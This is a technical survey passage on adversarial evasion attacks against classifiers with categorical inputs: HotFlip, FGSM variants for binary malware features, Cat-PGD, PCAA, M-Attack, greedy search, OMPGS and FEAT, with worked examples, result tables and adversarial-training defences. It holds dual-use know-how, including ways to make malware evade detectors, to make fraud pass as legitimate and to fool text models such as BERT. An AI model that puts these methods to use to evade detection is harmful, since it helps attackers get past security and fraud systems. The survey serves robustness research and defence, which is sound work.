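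How much time the gradient saves depends on the table. Adult's eight categorical columns have 99 options in total, so a row has only 91 possible single swaps, and a computer can try them all almost instantly. Even for pairs of swaps, there are fewer than 4,000 possibilities. The shortlist is more useful when columns have many options or the attacker wants to change several at once.

In *Towards Efficient and Domain-Agnostic Evasion Attack with High-dimensional Categorical Inputs*, Bao, Han and colleagues (2022) tested attacks on larger problems. One of their datasets describes network attacks as sequences of 20 log entries, each with 1,103 possible replacements, so there are about 22,000 possible single swaps. They compared GradAttack, which uses embedding gradients to select replacements, with OMPGS and FEAT, which use gradients to shortlist columns and then try changes on the classifier.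 The table gives the share of rows that each attack flipped within the budget.

| Dataset | Columns that may change | GradAttack | OMPGS | FEAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant and business reviews | 6 | 78% | 96% | 97% |
| Network attack logs | 5 | 59% | 77% | 92% |
| Windows malware | 14 | 67% | 80% | 91% |
| Patient records | 6 | 94% | 94% | 94% |

The attacks that tried out changes on the classifier did better than GradAttack on three datasets and equally well on the fourth. Bao and colleagues think a few very sensitive features made the patient records easy for all three attacks. The comparison doesn't test the swap score alone, though, because GradAttack also queries the classifier. On the network logs, it used about 2,100 queries per row, compared with 111 for FEAT. Its weaker results may be due more to how it combines changes than to errors in the gradient.

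### HotFlip and text

HotFlip originally attacked a neural network that read news articles character by character and sorted them into four topics. Each character is a categorical feature whose options are the letters and symbols of an alphabet. HotFlip replaces one character directly with another, so it needs no rounding rule. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) notes that the alternative to scoring swaps with the gradient would be a forward pass for every possible swap.

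To make several changes, Ebrahimi and colleagues used beam search, which keeps the most promising partly altered texts (ten in their experiments) and computes new gradients after each change. They allowed changes to up to 10% of an article's characters. The attack fooled the classifier on more than 90% of articles, counting only wrong answers given with at least 90% confidence. When they accepted wrong answers at 50% confidence, the attack changed 4.18% of the characters on average. A greedy search, which keeps only one altered text, was less effective.

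They also used a faster version to make training examples. This was the one-step attack with k swaps, which computed the gradient once and applied the k highest-scoring flips together. Training on these examples helped, but the full beam-search attack, which recomputed the gradient, still succeeded 69.32% of the time, down from 98.16%. Adding noise to the embeddings during training lowered the success rate only to 87.43%.

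Swapping an occupation or a loan purpose is more like replacing a word than changing a letter, because it usually changes the meaning. Readers classified articles with altered characters almost as well as the originals, with median accuracies of 85.71% and 87.49%. Because replacing a word is more likely to change the meaning, Ebrahimi and colleagues added rules when they attacked a word-level classifier of film reviews. Each new word had to have a similar embedding to the old one and the same part of speech. Under these rules, one or two replacements changed the model's classification of only 41 reviews, or 2% of those it had classified correctly. High success rates on characters may therefore be weak evidence of success on tables in which each swap has to be plausible.

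### Binary malware features

At about the same time, malware researchers adapted FGSM to columns that hold only 0 or 1. In *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware*, Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues (2018) described each Windows program by 22,761 such columns, one for each operating-system function that a program in their collection might call. To preserve what the malware does, their attacks could only add calls.

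A yes/no column needs only one entry, xⱼ. Flipping it from 0 to 1 changes the estimated loss by the gradient entry gⱼ, and flipping it from 1 to 0 changes the estimate by −gⱼ, so the swap score is (1 − 2xⱼ) · gⱼ.

Al-Dujaili and colleagues tested four attacks with 50 steps each. Two take FGSM steps of 0.02, which lets an entry move all the way from 0 to 1 over the 50 steps, and round at the end. The other two flip bits directly and keep the visited version with the highest loss. The table shows the share of malware that evaded an undefended network and one trained on rFGSM examples.

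| Attack | How it gets to 0s and 1s | Undefended | Trained on rFGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | | 8.1% | 5.7% |
| dFGSM | rounds up entries above a fixed threshold | 99.7% | 7.0% |
| rFGSM | draws a random threshold between 0 and 1 for each entry | 99.7% | 5.9% |
| BGA (bit gradient ascent) | flips every bit whose score is at least the root mean square of the gradient entries | 99.7% | 5.9% |
| BCA (bit coordinate ascent) | flips the one bit with the highest score | 41.7% | 6.8% |

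Under rFGSM's random threshold, an entry of 0.7 has a 70% chance of becoming 1. *Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* (2025) still describes fixed and random rounding as the two main approaches, with 0.5 as the typical fixed threshold. The choice between them seems to make little difference to the attack, as *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019) also found. One reason may be that an entry is already at 0 or 1 after 50 steps in a constant direction.

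Random rounding was more helpful in training. It gave the network about four times as many different malware examples as ordinary training did, and the resulting model resisted all four attacks. But when the model was trained on dFGSM examples, 21.1% of malware evaded it under rFGSM and 27.4% under BCA.

BCA is the closest of the four to the swap-score attack. Its low result of 41.7% may partly reflect its budget rather than the method, because BCA could add at most 50 calls while the other three attacks had no limit.

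BCA's formula as printed also has a flaw. It picks the highest-scoring bit from all the bits, including those for calls that the attack may not remove. If the best flip is a forbidden removal, the formula restores the bit and leaves the program unchanged. Every later step then makes the same choice, so the attack is stuck. If the experiments followed the printed formula, this could explain many of BCA's failures. An earlier attack that Al-Dujaili and colleagues describe as similar reached 99.7% on the same network. An attacker can avoid the problem by excluding forbidden flips before picking the best one.

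## Many small steps: BIM and PGD over mixtures of categories

The swap score relies on the gradient at the original row and does not account for interactions between swaps. On numerical columns, BIM and PGD reduce both problems by taking small steps and recomputing the gradient after each one. An attacker can do the same with categories by using a relaxation, in which a column can hold a mixture of options during the attack, such as 60% driver and 40% nurse, and then converting the mixture to a single category at the end. Dyrmishi and colleagues count 19 gradient attacks on tables, 13 of them adapted from image attacks, and note that categorical features in particular often need more specialised methods.

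### Mixtures and averaged embeddings

A mixture of three loan purposes is a vector π on the probability simplex, which here is a triangle. The triangle's corners are the one-hot vectors, and every other point is a mixture that no real row contains.

The network also has to accept a mixture as input. In an attack on text classifiers, Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, do this by averaging the embeddings:

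e(π) = π₁e(1) + π₂e(2) + … + π_d e(d),

where d is the number of options. With the embeddings used earlier, (0.2, 0.5) for driver and (0.7, 0.1) for nurse, a mixture of 60% driver and 40% nurse gives (0.40, 0.34). At a corner the formula returns the ordinary embedding, so predictions on real rows stay the same. Unlike a lookup, a weighted average also passes gradients back to the weights. The gradient for option b is h · e(b), as in the swap score, but the attacker can now recompute it at every mixture along the way.

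### Projecting back onto the simplex

A gradient step usually takes the vector off the simplex, so PGD's projection has to bring it back to the nearest point there. Carreira-Perpiñán and Wang (2013), in *Projection onto the probability simplex*, give a short proof for an exact method:

1. Sort the entries from largest to smallest: u₁ ≥ u₂ ≥ … ≥ u_d.
2. For each j, compute the shift that makes the j largest entries add up to 1: λⱼ = (1 − u₁ − … − uⱼ) / j.
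3. Find the largest j for which uⱼ + λⱼ is still positive, and call its shift λ.
4. Add λ to every entry of the original vector and set any negative result to 0.

The method works because moving to the nearest point on the simplex shifts all the entries that stay positive by the same amount and sets the rest, which are the smallest, to 0. Sorting takes most of the running time.

Applicant C's purpose starts at (0, 1, 0), with the options in the order car, debt consolidation, home repair. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the gradient stays fixed at (0.8, −0.2, 0.1) and the step size is 0.5. The first step gives (0.4, 0.9, 0.05). The sorted entries are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.05, and the three shifts are 0.1, −0.15 and about −0.117. The second entry stays positive after its shift (0.4 − 0.15 = 0.25) but the third does not (0.05 − 0.117 < 0), so λ is −0.15 and the result is (0.25, 0.75, 0).

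| Step | After the gradient step | After projection | With clipping to 0–1 instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.4, 0.9, 0.05) | (0.25, 0.75, 0) | (0.4, 0.9, 0.05) |
| 2 | (0.65, 0.65, 0.05) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.8, 0.8, 0.1) |
| 3 | (0.9, 0.4, 0.05) | (0.75, 0.25, 0) | (1, 0.7, 0.15) |
| 4 | (1.15, 0.15, 0.05) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0.6, 0.2) |

After two steps, car and debt consolidation have equal weight. After the third step, car has the largest weight, so rounding would now change the category. After the fourth, the vector represents a single category and needs no rounding.

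The last column shows the same gradient steps with each entry clipped separately, as BIM does. Djilani and colleagues also describe PGD's projection for tabular data as a clip function that keeps the row within bounds. Clipping this way doesn't make the entries add up to 1, and after 20 steps the vector is (1, 0, 1), a loan for both a car and home repair. BIM, which uses only the sign of each gradient entry, reaches the same vector in two steps. This is why attacks on the simplex generally use the gradient itself instead of its sign.

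Projection also removes the problem of shifted gradients, because adding the same number to all of a column's gradient entries changes λ but not the projected point. When only two options have any weight, each step shifts weight from one to the other by half the step size times the swap score. In the example, the swap score for car is 0.8 + 0.2 = 1, so each step moves 0.25 and a full swap takes four steps. Progress can be very slow when the model is confident and the gradient is tiny. With a swap score of 0.02 and a step size of 0.01, a full swap would take 10,000 steps.

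### Cat-PGD: a budget in money

Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, argue that the budget should be measured by the attacker's expenses instead of by a distance. For example, changing a transaction's device from an Android phone to an iPhone costs the attacker money, but nobody can say whether the change is imperceptible.

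Cat-PGD builds this kind of budget into PGD. Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues introduced it in *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings* (2023). Each categorical column has a cost matrix whose entry (j, k) is the cost of changing option j to option k. Keeping the same option costs nothing, an impossible change has infinite cost, and a change may cost more in one direction than in the other. For a dataset of card transactions, Kireev et al. priced a Yahoo email address at $0.12, an address that requires an internet contract at $50, and a stolen Visa card at $20. A row's total cost is the sum over its columns. They sort numerical columns into ten bins, so the attack treats every column as categorical.

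The cost of a mixture is its weighted L1 distance from the original one-hot vector, where each entry is weighted by the price of swapping to that option. Keeping the current option costs $0, so this distance equals the average price of the mixture. For example, a mixture with 25% on a $20 card and the rest on the current card costs $5.

The algorithm then runs as follows.

1. Start with a change δ of zero.
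2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current mixture, using averaged embeddings.
3. Add the gradient times the step size to δ.
4. Project each column onto its simplex, then project the whole row onto the set of affordable changes. Repeat this pair of projections 20 times.
5. Return to line 2, for 20 gradient steps in all, and output the final mixture.

The projections in line 4 have to be repeated because each can undo the other. Suppose it costs $20 to change C's purpose to car and $5 to change it to home repair, and the budget is $10. The first two steps in the table above cost $5 and $10, so both are within budget. The third gradient step gives (0.9, 0.4, 0.05), which projects to (0.75, 0.25, 0) and costs $15. The nearest affordable vector is (0.5, 0.25, 0), but its entries add up to only 0.75. Projecting that onto the simplex gives about (0.58, 0.33, 0.08), which is over budget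 again.

Alternating between the two projections leads to a point that satisfies both conditions, but not always to the nearest one. To fix this, Cat-PGD uses Dykstra's algorithm, which Tibshirani (2017) explains in *Dykstra's Algorithm, ADMM, and Coordinate Descent*. The algorithm stores what each projection removed and adds it back before the next projection onto the same set. In the example, plain alternation ends at about (0.47, 0.41, 0.12), while Dykstra's algorithm approaches the nearest point, about (0.50, 0.49, 0.02).

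One formula in Cat-PGD, as printed, multiplies the cost matrix by the current one-hot vector. This selects the column of costs for changing into the current category, but the budget should use the row of costs for changing out of it, so anyone reimplementing the attack should check the formula. In one of the paper's datasets, changing from a free email address to a paid one costs $10 and the reverse costs $0.10, so under the printed formula an attacker could get a paid address for $0.10.

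### What Cat-PGD achieved

Kireev and colleagues built Cat-PGD for adversarial training, in which the attack keeps generating new altered rows for the model to learn from. They already had an attack that searches a graph of definite swaps, but it took 1 to 10 seconds per row. At that speed, one pass through 100,000 rows would take 28 to 278 hours, and training needs many passes.

They trained TabNet with Cat-PGD on three balanced datasets and then attacked it with the graph search, so the test used only definite categories. The table gives accuracy in percent.

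| Dataset | Budget | Ordinary training: clean | Ordinary training: attacked | Cat-PGD: clean | Cat-PGD: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card transactions (IEEE-CIS) | $10 | 79.0 | 40.1 | 74.9 | 72.6 |
| Bank account applications (BAF) | $1 | 75.5 | 48.3 | 70.9 | 70.4 |
| Simulated card purchases (Credit) | $100 | 83.1 | 70.6 | 72.8 | 72.6 |

The attack only tries to make fraud look legitimate, so half of the rows are never attacked. An accuracy of 40.1% may therefore mean that nearly all the fraud was classified as legitimate. Training with Cat-PGD helped a lot on the first two datasets. On the third, it raised accuracy under attack by only 2 points and lowered accuracy on unaltered rows by more than 10, which is worthwhile only if attacks are very common.

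Cat-PGD also did better than the earlier training method by Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, which let the entries take any non-negative values instead of keeping them on the simplex. The two methods also used different cost models, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to the simplex constraint.

Trees have no gradients for Cat-PGD to follow, but they can use embeddings from a network trained with Cat-PGD. Kireev and colleagues merged very close embeddings and used the result as input to ordinary tree ensembles. On the card transactions, a random forest's accuracy under attack rose from 48.0% to 81.0%, the same as its accuracy on unaltered rows. Merging probably gave identical embeddings to the categories the attacker could switch between within its budget, so swapping them no longer changed the forest's input.

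### PCAA: a probability for every option

*Probabilistic Categorical Adversarial Attack and Adversarial Training* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2023) presents PCAA, an attack that also gives every option a weight but treats the weights as probabilities. The attacker produces an altered row by drawing one option from each column's distribution. PCAA looks for distributions that maximise the expected loss of the drawn rows while keeping the chance of more than k changed columns small.

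Cat-PGD's loss differs from the expected loss. Cat-PGD averages the embeddings and runs the network once on the result, while the expected loss is the average of the network's losses on many rows, each with a single category for every categorical feature.

Its exact computation would require every possible row, and a random draw passes no gradient back to the probabilities. PCAA gets around both problems with the Gumbel-softmax trick from Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*. The trick starts with an exact way to draw an option. For each option i, take a random number uᵢ between 0 and 1, compute the noise gᵢ = −log(−log uᵢ), and choose the option with the largest log πᵢ + gᵢ. Each option then wins with probability πᵢ. Choosing the largest value has no useful gradient, so Jang and colleagues replace it with a smooth version:

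yᵢ = exp((log πᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log πⱼ + gⱼ)/τ).

The temperature τ controls how close the resulting mixture is to a definite category. Suppose the probabilities for C's purpose are (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) and the noise is (1.2, 0.1, −0.3), so the draw selects car. At τ = 1 the mixture is (0.57, 0.38, 0.04), and at τ = 0.1 it is (0.98, 0.02, 0.00). The randomness is now in the noise, so the attacker can backpropagate through the formula to the probabilities. A low temperature gives almost definite categories but erratic gradients, and a high one gives steadier gradients for inputs that no real row contains. Jang and colleagues start with a high temperature and lower it during training.

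In each step PCAA draws several such samples, averages their gradients and moves the weights uphill. The weights only have to lie between 0 and a large constant C, because the formula normalises them, so this attack needs no simplex projection. (The published clipping line keeps the larger of the new weight and C. It should keep the smaller.)

The limit on the number of changes also has to be differentiable. For each column, Xu and colleagues take the cross-entropy between the distribution and the current option, which is −log of the probability that the column stays the same. They penalise the sum over columns when it exceeds a threshold ζ. This sum is never less than the expected number of changes, but it only roughly tracks the actual count. With ζ = 3, one column may change with 95% probability, or four columns may each change with 50% probability. With four such columns, 69% of draws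 change two or more, and those draws are useless if the budget is one.

For this reason Xu and colleagues run the attack with several values of ζ and draw 100 rows for each. They count the attack as a success if any draw fools the model within the budget.

### PCAA against search

They compared PCAA with four searches, each of which selects the k most influential columns and then looks for the best replacements in them. The full search tries every combination of options in the selected columns, while the greedy search chooses replacements one column at a time. Each also has a faster version that selects the columns by gradient. The table gives the success rate and average running time for three of the five attacks. The network attack logs are the ones Bao and colleagues used, the news data consist of characters, and the gene data have 60 columns with five options each.

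| Dataset | Allowed changes | Full search | Greedy search | PCAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network attack logs | 1 | 66.1%, 38.5 s | 66.1%, 35.4 s | 67.6%, 14.0 s |
| | 2 | 81.2%, 2,028 s | 71.3%, 38.1 s | 80.5%, 13.8 s |
| | 5 | over 10 hours | 91.2%, 43.2 s | 96.6%, 14.6 s |
| News articles | 1 | 41.2%, 15.3 s | 41.2%, 15.3 s | 46.3%, 16.0 s |
| | 4 | 83.1%, 19,160 s | 74.5%, 15.7 s | 84.7%, 17.8 s |
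| | 5 | over 10 hours | 86.6%, 15.9 s | 90.2%, 17.4 s |
| Gene sequences | 1 | 72.1%, 0.9 s | 72.1%, 0.9 s | 72.1%, 3.3 s |
| | 5 | 92.6%, 8.3 s | 83.7%, 0.9 s | 92.9%, 3.0 s |

PCAA's running time hardly depends on the budget. The full search slows down quickly as the budget grows, because two columns of the network logs already have about 1.2 million combinations. The greedy search that selects columns by gradient took under 5 seconds on the logs, but with five changes it succeeded on only 82.4% of rows.

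With one allowed change, PCAA beats the full search by 5 points on the news articles, although the full search tries every possible swap and no other attack should beat it by much. The search keeps the row with the highest loss, while PCAA accepts any row that fools the model, and with four news topics these can be different rows. This effect seems too small to explain the 5-point gap, so the two attacks may not have had exactly the same options.

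The advantage also depends on the size of the table. On the gene sequences, greedy search was three times as fast as PCAA, and the full search matched PCAA's success rate in a few seconds. On a table as small as Adult, an attacker with a small budget can try every swap and has little reason to use PCAA. For larger problems, Xu and colleagues didn't test PCAA against FEAT, the most successful attack on the network logs in the comparison by Bao and colleagues. PCAA's lead over the best searches may therefore be smaller than the reported results suggest.

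Like Cat-PGD, PCAA is useful for training because it can attack a whole batch of rows at once. On the news articles, the full search caused errors on 83.1% of texts after ordinary training, 64.3% after training on HotFlip examples and 50.7% after training on PCAA examples. The error rate on unaltered texts rose from 8.7% with ordinary training to 14.0% with HotFlip examples and 14.6% with PCAA examples.

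### Numerical and categorical columns together

None of PCAA's three test datasets has numerical columns. M-Attack, introduced by Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) in *Towards Generating Adversarial Examples on Mixed-type Data*, attacks numerical and categorical columns together. Each step updates the numerical columns by PGD under an L1 budget, which favours large changes to a few columns, and the categorical distributions with the Gumbel-softmax gradient. Both updates optimize the same loss, so the attack can find an income and a loan purpose that are effective in combination.

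M-Attack updates the numerical and categorical columns jointly. It was tested on a small MLP against attacks that change the numerical columns first and then search the categories. The three datasets covered card transactions, home loans and online advertisements, with 7 to 32 categorical columns. M-Attack succeeded more often than the other attacks on the card transactions and the advertisements, while every attack succeeded easily on the home loans. M-Attack was slower than PGD followed by a greedy search.

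To count as a success here, an attack also had to pass an outlier check, which rejected any row that looked less typical than 90% of the real ones. M-Attack penalizes unusual combinations of values. In a further test, the competing attacks used the same penalty, and M-Attack still reached a higher loss for a given degree of unusualness. Joint updates therefore seem to help independently of the penalty.

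### The gap left by rounding

A mixture of categories can fool the model even when no single category nearby does. Suppose a column has two options, debt consolidation with embedding −1 and car with embedding +1, and the log-odds of the correct class are 3|e| − 1, where e is the embedding. Two ordinary network units can compute this function. Both options give log-odds of 2, so the model classifies either one correctly. A half-and-half mixture has an embedding of 0 and log-odds of −1, so the model gets it wrong. A gradient attack that starts at −1 moves straight to this mixture, which counts as a success, but rounding it to either category makes the prediction correct again.

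Logistic regression has no such dips between categories. Its loss is a convex function of the mixture, meaning it bends only upward, so the highest loss on the simplex is always at a corner.

Even then, a budget can create a gap by cutting off the corners. In the Cat-PGD example, the projected mixture after three steps was about (0.50, 0.49, 0.02), with a cost of $10. An attacker can't buy half a swap, so if the attack stopped there, the mixture would have to be rounded. Rounding to the largest entry would choose car, which costs $20, twice the budget.

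PCAA's expected loss avoids the first kind of gap in principle, because every drawn row consists of definite categories, and if the average loss over those rows is high, at least one of them has a loss at least that high. In practice the gap partly returns, because the gradients come from Gumbel-softmax samples, which are mixtures at any temperature above zero. The row with the high loss may also exceed the budget. Drawing many rows and checking each one on the model solves both problems, as long as at least one row stays within the budget and fools the model.

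Other attacks use the same remedy. M-Attack draws several rows and keeps the one with the highest value of its objective. Guo and colleagues warn that some draws may fail even after a successful optimisation, so they keep drawing until one fools the model or they reach a maximum number. On news articles, their attack lowered the accuracy of the language model BERT from 95.1% to 2.5%. An attacker can change many positions in a text, so a few poorly rounded ones matter less than they would in a table with two categorical columns.

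Another approach is to use definite categories during the attack. Jang and colleagues describe a straight-through version of their trick, in which the network receives the winning category but the gradient comes from the smooth mixture. The loss is then always computed on a real category, though the gradient doesn't quite match it. When they trained generative models of handwritten digits, the plain version had a lower test loss than the straight-through version (101.5 against 107.8), even though the test used definite categories. Training on mixtures therefore didn't prevent good results on definite categories, but that task differs from attacking a single row.

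*Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues (2018), shows how much less effective an attack can be when it doesn't test its replacements on the model. Their Gumbel Attack trains a network on Gumbel-softmax mixtures to propose replacements, then takes the top proposal for each word. It was the fastest attack they tested, but replacing two words in film reviews lowered the classifier's accuracy by about 25%, compared with 75% for a greedy search that tried replacements on the model. Part of the difference may come from using one trained network for all texts instead of optimising each text separately.

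On tabular data, Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso found that PGD with mixtures rounded to single categories did worse than graph search in both success rate and cost. A tester can measure how much rounding hurts by comparing the success rate before and after it on the same rows. If the drop is large, a small search around the mixture may recover some of the lost successes. For example, keeping the two highest-weighted categories in each of Adult's eight categorical columns gives 256 candidate rows, which fit in one batch.

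A tester can also check that the rounding took place. Silva and colleagues point out that the one-hot entries of a categorical column must add up to 1,000 over 1,000 valid rows. Mixtures pass this test too, so the tester should also check that every entry is 0 or 1.

Cat-PGD has no rounding step, and training doesn't need one. The mixtures within the budget include every definite row within the budget, so a model that resists all the mixtures also resists all the real swaps. However, the model also learns to resist inputs that no attacker can produce. In the simulated card purchases, changing the merchant's city costs $0.10 per kilometre, so a budget of $100 pays for a move of 1,000 km. A mixture within the same budget can put 10% of its weight on a city 10,000 km away. Such impossible inputs may partly explain why accuracy on unaltered rows fell so far on that dataset.

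## Finding the most susceptible attributes and choosing their replacements

An attacker who may change only k categorical columns has to decide which columns to change and what to put in them. Mixture methods make both choices together by moving weight between the options in every column. Search methods instead keep a single category in each column and test altered rows on the model, often using the gradient to decide which rows to test.

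Take a table with 20 categorical columns of ten options each and a budget of k = 3. There are 1,140 ways to pick three of the 20 columns. Each picked column has nine possible replacements, so every set of three allows 9³ = 729 combinations, which gives 1,140 × 729 = 831,060 rows. For n columns with m options each, the number is

C(n, k) · (m − 1)ᵏ,

where C(n, k) counts the ways to pick k columns out of n. A small network can classify 831,060 rows fairly quickly, but for k = 10 the number is about 640 trillion.

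In *Towards Understanding the Robustness Against Evasion Attack on Categorical Data*, Bao, Han and colleagues (2022) describe certifying robustness, or proving that no allowed set of changes flips the prediction, as NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time, so attackers look for a good set of changes instead of the best one.

### Greedy search

The simplest search makes one change at a time. In the example, the attacker tries all 180 single swaps and keeps the best one, then tries the 171 swaps in the other 19 columns, then the 162 swaps in the remaining 18. The attacker therefore tests 513 rows instead of 831,060.

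*Attackability Characterization of Adversarial Evasion Attack on Discrete Data* (Wang et al., 2020) uses a more careful version called forward stepwise greedy search (FSGS). Because a change that helped at first can become useless or harmful once others are in place, FSGS tries each new change with every subset of the earlier ones. This takes 180 + 342 + 648 = 1,170 rows in the example. The number of subsets doubles with every round, so ten changes would take 110,394 rows.

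The Greedy Attack by Yang and colleagues needs much less computation because it doesn't try every swap. It masks each word of a text in turn with neutral padding and ranks the words by how much the masking hurts the prediction. It then takes the top k words and tries every replacement for each, one word after another. On the example table, it would evaluate 20 + 3 × 9 = 47 rows.

On film reviews and Yahoo questions, this attack was more effective than the alternatives Yang and colleagues tested, including some that ranked words by gradient size. On news articles, changing five characters reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance. The second-best attack there used the same kind of ranking but only masked the chosen characters, so choosing good replacements helps beyond choosing good positions.

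A table usually has no neutral padding value, though. If the occupation column has an "unknown" option, a lender's model may associate it with higher risk, and masking with "unknown" would then make occupation look more influential than it is.

### Shortlisting changes by gradient

FSGS is slow on large problems because it tries every available change in every round. Wang and colleagues speed it up with orthogonal matching pursuit, a signal-processing technique that builds an approximation by repeatedly adding the piece that best matches the unexplained remainder. Their attack, OMPGS, replaces that remainder with the gradient, which it recomputes after each change.

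1. Take every subset of the changes chosen so far, apply it to the row and compute the gradient.
2. Shortlist the changes whose gradient entries are largest in absolute size.
3. Run each shortlisted change through the model together with that subset.
4. Add the change that gives the highest score for the wrong class.

With a shortlist of ten, three changes take 10 + 20 + 40 = 70 model runs and seven gradient computations in the example.

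Wang and colleagues attacked LSTMs, networks that read a sequence one item at a time, on network attack logs and patient records. Each patient record has up to 200 visits, with 4,130 possible diagnosis codes. FSGS could run for up to an hour and the other attacks for up to a minute. The table gives the results with ten shortlisted candidates.

| Attack | How it finds the next change | Logs: success | Logs: changes | Patients: success | Patients: changes |
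|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSGS | tries everything | 100% | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 |
| SGS | best of ten random candidates | 89% | 1.72 | 25% | 3.63 |
| OMPGS-Rand | random pick from the ten largest gradients | 96% | 3.37 | 97% | 2.91 |
| OMPGS | best of the ten largest gradients | 98% | 1.52 | 98% | 1.82 |
| GradAttack | best combination of the ten largest gradients | 100% | 3.86 | 98% | 6.35 |

Trying the shortlisted changes on the model, rather than picking one at random from the shortlist, reduced the number of changes needed by more than a third on the patient records and by more than half on the logs. But FSGS needed only one change for every row, so each row had at least one change that worked on its own, and OMPGS often failed to find one.

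One possible reason is that OMPGS ranks raw gradient entries instead of swap scores. In the earlier loan example, car has the largest gradient entry, so with a shortlist of one, OMPGS would miss the better swap, which is to a permanent contract. Ranking whole columns by the length of their gradient vectors has the same problem, because the length is 0.75 for purpose and only 0.59 for contract type. Swap scores avoid this and need no extra gradient computation.

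### FEAT: adding a multi-armed bandit

OMPGS still re-examines every subset of earlier changes. FEAT, by Bao and colleagues, avoids this by treating the choice of column as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler divides plays between slot machines that have paid well and machines that are mostly untested. Each column is a machine, and each change to that column is a play.

The attack first keeps the L columns with the largest gradients. It then changes each of them and records a reward, which is the highest probability of a wrong class minus the probability of the true class, plus 1 to keep it from being negative. After that, it repeatedly changes the column with the highest upper confidence bound,

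B = r + √(α · v · log t / c) + log t / c,

where r is the column's average reward, v the variance of its rewards, c the number of times the attack has chosen it, and t the number of rounds so far. The last two terms are large for columns that the attack has rarely tried, and α controls the weight of the first of these terms. After τ rounds, FEAT computes a new gradient and makes a new shortlist. (As printed, the average reward divides by all rounds instead of by the times the attack chose the column. This unfairly lowers the scores of rarely tried columns.)

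Bao and colleagues set τ to a third of the budget. Their budgets are five or six changes, so the bandit makes only about two choices before it restarts and has little chance to learn. Much of FEAT's advantage probably comes from the shortlist and from not re-examining old subsets.

They also tested FEAT-B, a version that picks columns at random instead of by gradient. Each cell gives the success rate, model queries per row and running time.

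| Dataset | FSGS | FEAT-B | FEAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 97%, 24,000, 0.52 s | 90%, 2,057, 0.14 s | 97%, 887, 0.14 s |
| Network attack logs | 80%, 37,000, 136 s | 74%, 2,500, 19.5 s | 92%, 111, 0.28 s |
| Windows malware | 88%, 213,256, 435 s | 87%, 9,959, 3.65 s | 91%, 5,923, 2.89 s |
| Patient records | 84%, 58,000, 482 s | 94%, 7,108, 167 s | 94%, 20, 0.35 s |

OMPGS took 2 seconds on the logs, 27.5 on the patient records and 360 on the malware. FSGS did worse here than in the test by Wang and colleagues, probably in part because it had 1,000 seconds instead of an hour. The classifier for the logs also had a different task, predicting the threat level instead of the next action.

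Choosing columns by gradient added 18 points on the logs and nothing on the patient records. The earlier test helps explain the second result. SGS, which picked ten random combinations of visit and diagnosis code, succeeded on only 25% of patients, while FEAT-B, which picks random visits but can search through the codes, succeeded on 94%. This suggests that the model is sensitive to a few diagnosis codes and much less sensitive to which visit they appear in, so for these records choosing the replacement matters more than choosing the column.

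FEAT's query counts leave it unclear how the attack chooses replacements. The published complexity formula assumes that the attack tries every option of each shortlisted column. On the logs, that would take at least 1,103 queries per shortlist, one for each possible replacement, but the measured average is 111. Either the attack also used the gradient to narrow down the options, or the count leaves out some evaluations.

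Using the published formulas, the methods would take the following numbers of rows on the table with 20 columns of ten options.

| Method | k = 3 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Every combination | 831,060 | about 640 trillion |
| FSGS | 1,170 | 110,394 |
| Simple greedy search | 513 | 1,395 |
| OMPGS, ten shortlisted changes | 70 | 10,230 |
| FEAT, five shortlisted columns | 138 | 192 |
| Greedy Attack | 47 | 110 |

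For three changes, even FSGS is computationally feasible, so a tester has little reason to accept a weaker search. FEAT becomes worthwhile when the budget or the number of options is large.

*AdvCat* (Orsini, Bao and colleagues, 2022) tested the bandit without gradients, along with FSGS and SGS, on fake-news detectors. With at most 10% of the words changed, one detector of false political statements was 20% accurate after FSGS, 16% after SGS and 33% after the bandit. SGS tries only a random subset of the candidates that FSGS tries, but it lowered accuracy more, probably because the slower FSGS was more likely to reach the limit of 1,000 seconds per text.

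### When a greedy choice has a guarantee

Greedy search has a guarantee when the changes show diminishing returns. Let S be a set of changes, and let g(S) be the highest score for the wrong class that the attacker can reach by making some or all of them. The function g is submodular if, for every set S contained in a larger set T and every change a outside T,

g(S ∪ a) − g(S) ≥ g(T ∪ a) − g(T).

Submodularity means that a change never helps the attacker more after other changes than it would have before them. If g is submodular, equals 0 when nothing has been changed, and never decreases as changes are added, greedy search reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value.

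Neural networks rarely satisfy this condition exactly, so Wang and colleagues use a weaker version. For a starting set S and a group of changes A, they take the sum of the gains from adding each change to S alone and divide it by the gain from adding them all together. The submodularity ratio γ is the smallest value of this fraction over all starting sets S and all groups A up to a given size. Greedy search then reaches at least 1 − e^(−γ) of the best value, which is 39% for γ = 0.5 and 0% for γ = 0.

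Even a ratio of 1 doesn't guarantee a successful attack. If the best set of three changes raises the probability of the wrong class to 0.7, greedy search is guaranteed only to reach at least 0.44, and a probability of 0.44 would leave a two-class prediction unchanged.

On the other hand, greedy search can be optimal without submodularity. Suppose a logistic regression assigns log-odds of −3 to the wrong class, and two swaps in different columns each add 2. The probability of the wrong class rises from 0.05 to 0.27 and then to 0.73, so the second swap adds more probability than the first. Greedy search still finds the best set because the effects are additive on the log-odds scale.

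Wang and colleagues also trained LSTMs with only positive weights, which makes g submodular. The restriction lowered accuracy from 96.0% to 88.7% on the logs and by 0.3 points on the patient records. It also made the models easier to attack. With ten candidates per round, OMPGS needed an average of 1.01 changes instead of 1.52 on the logs, and 1.47 instead of 1.82 on the patient records.

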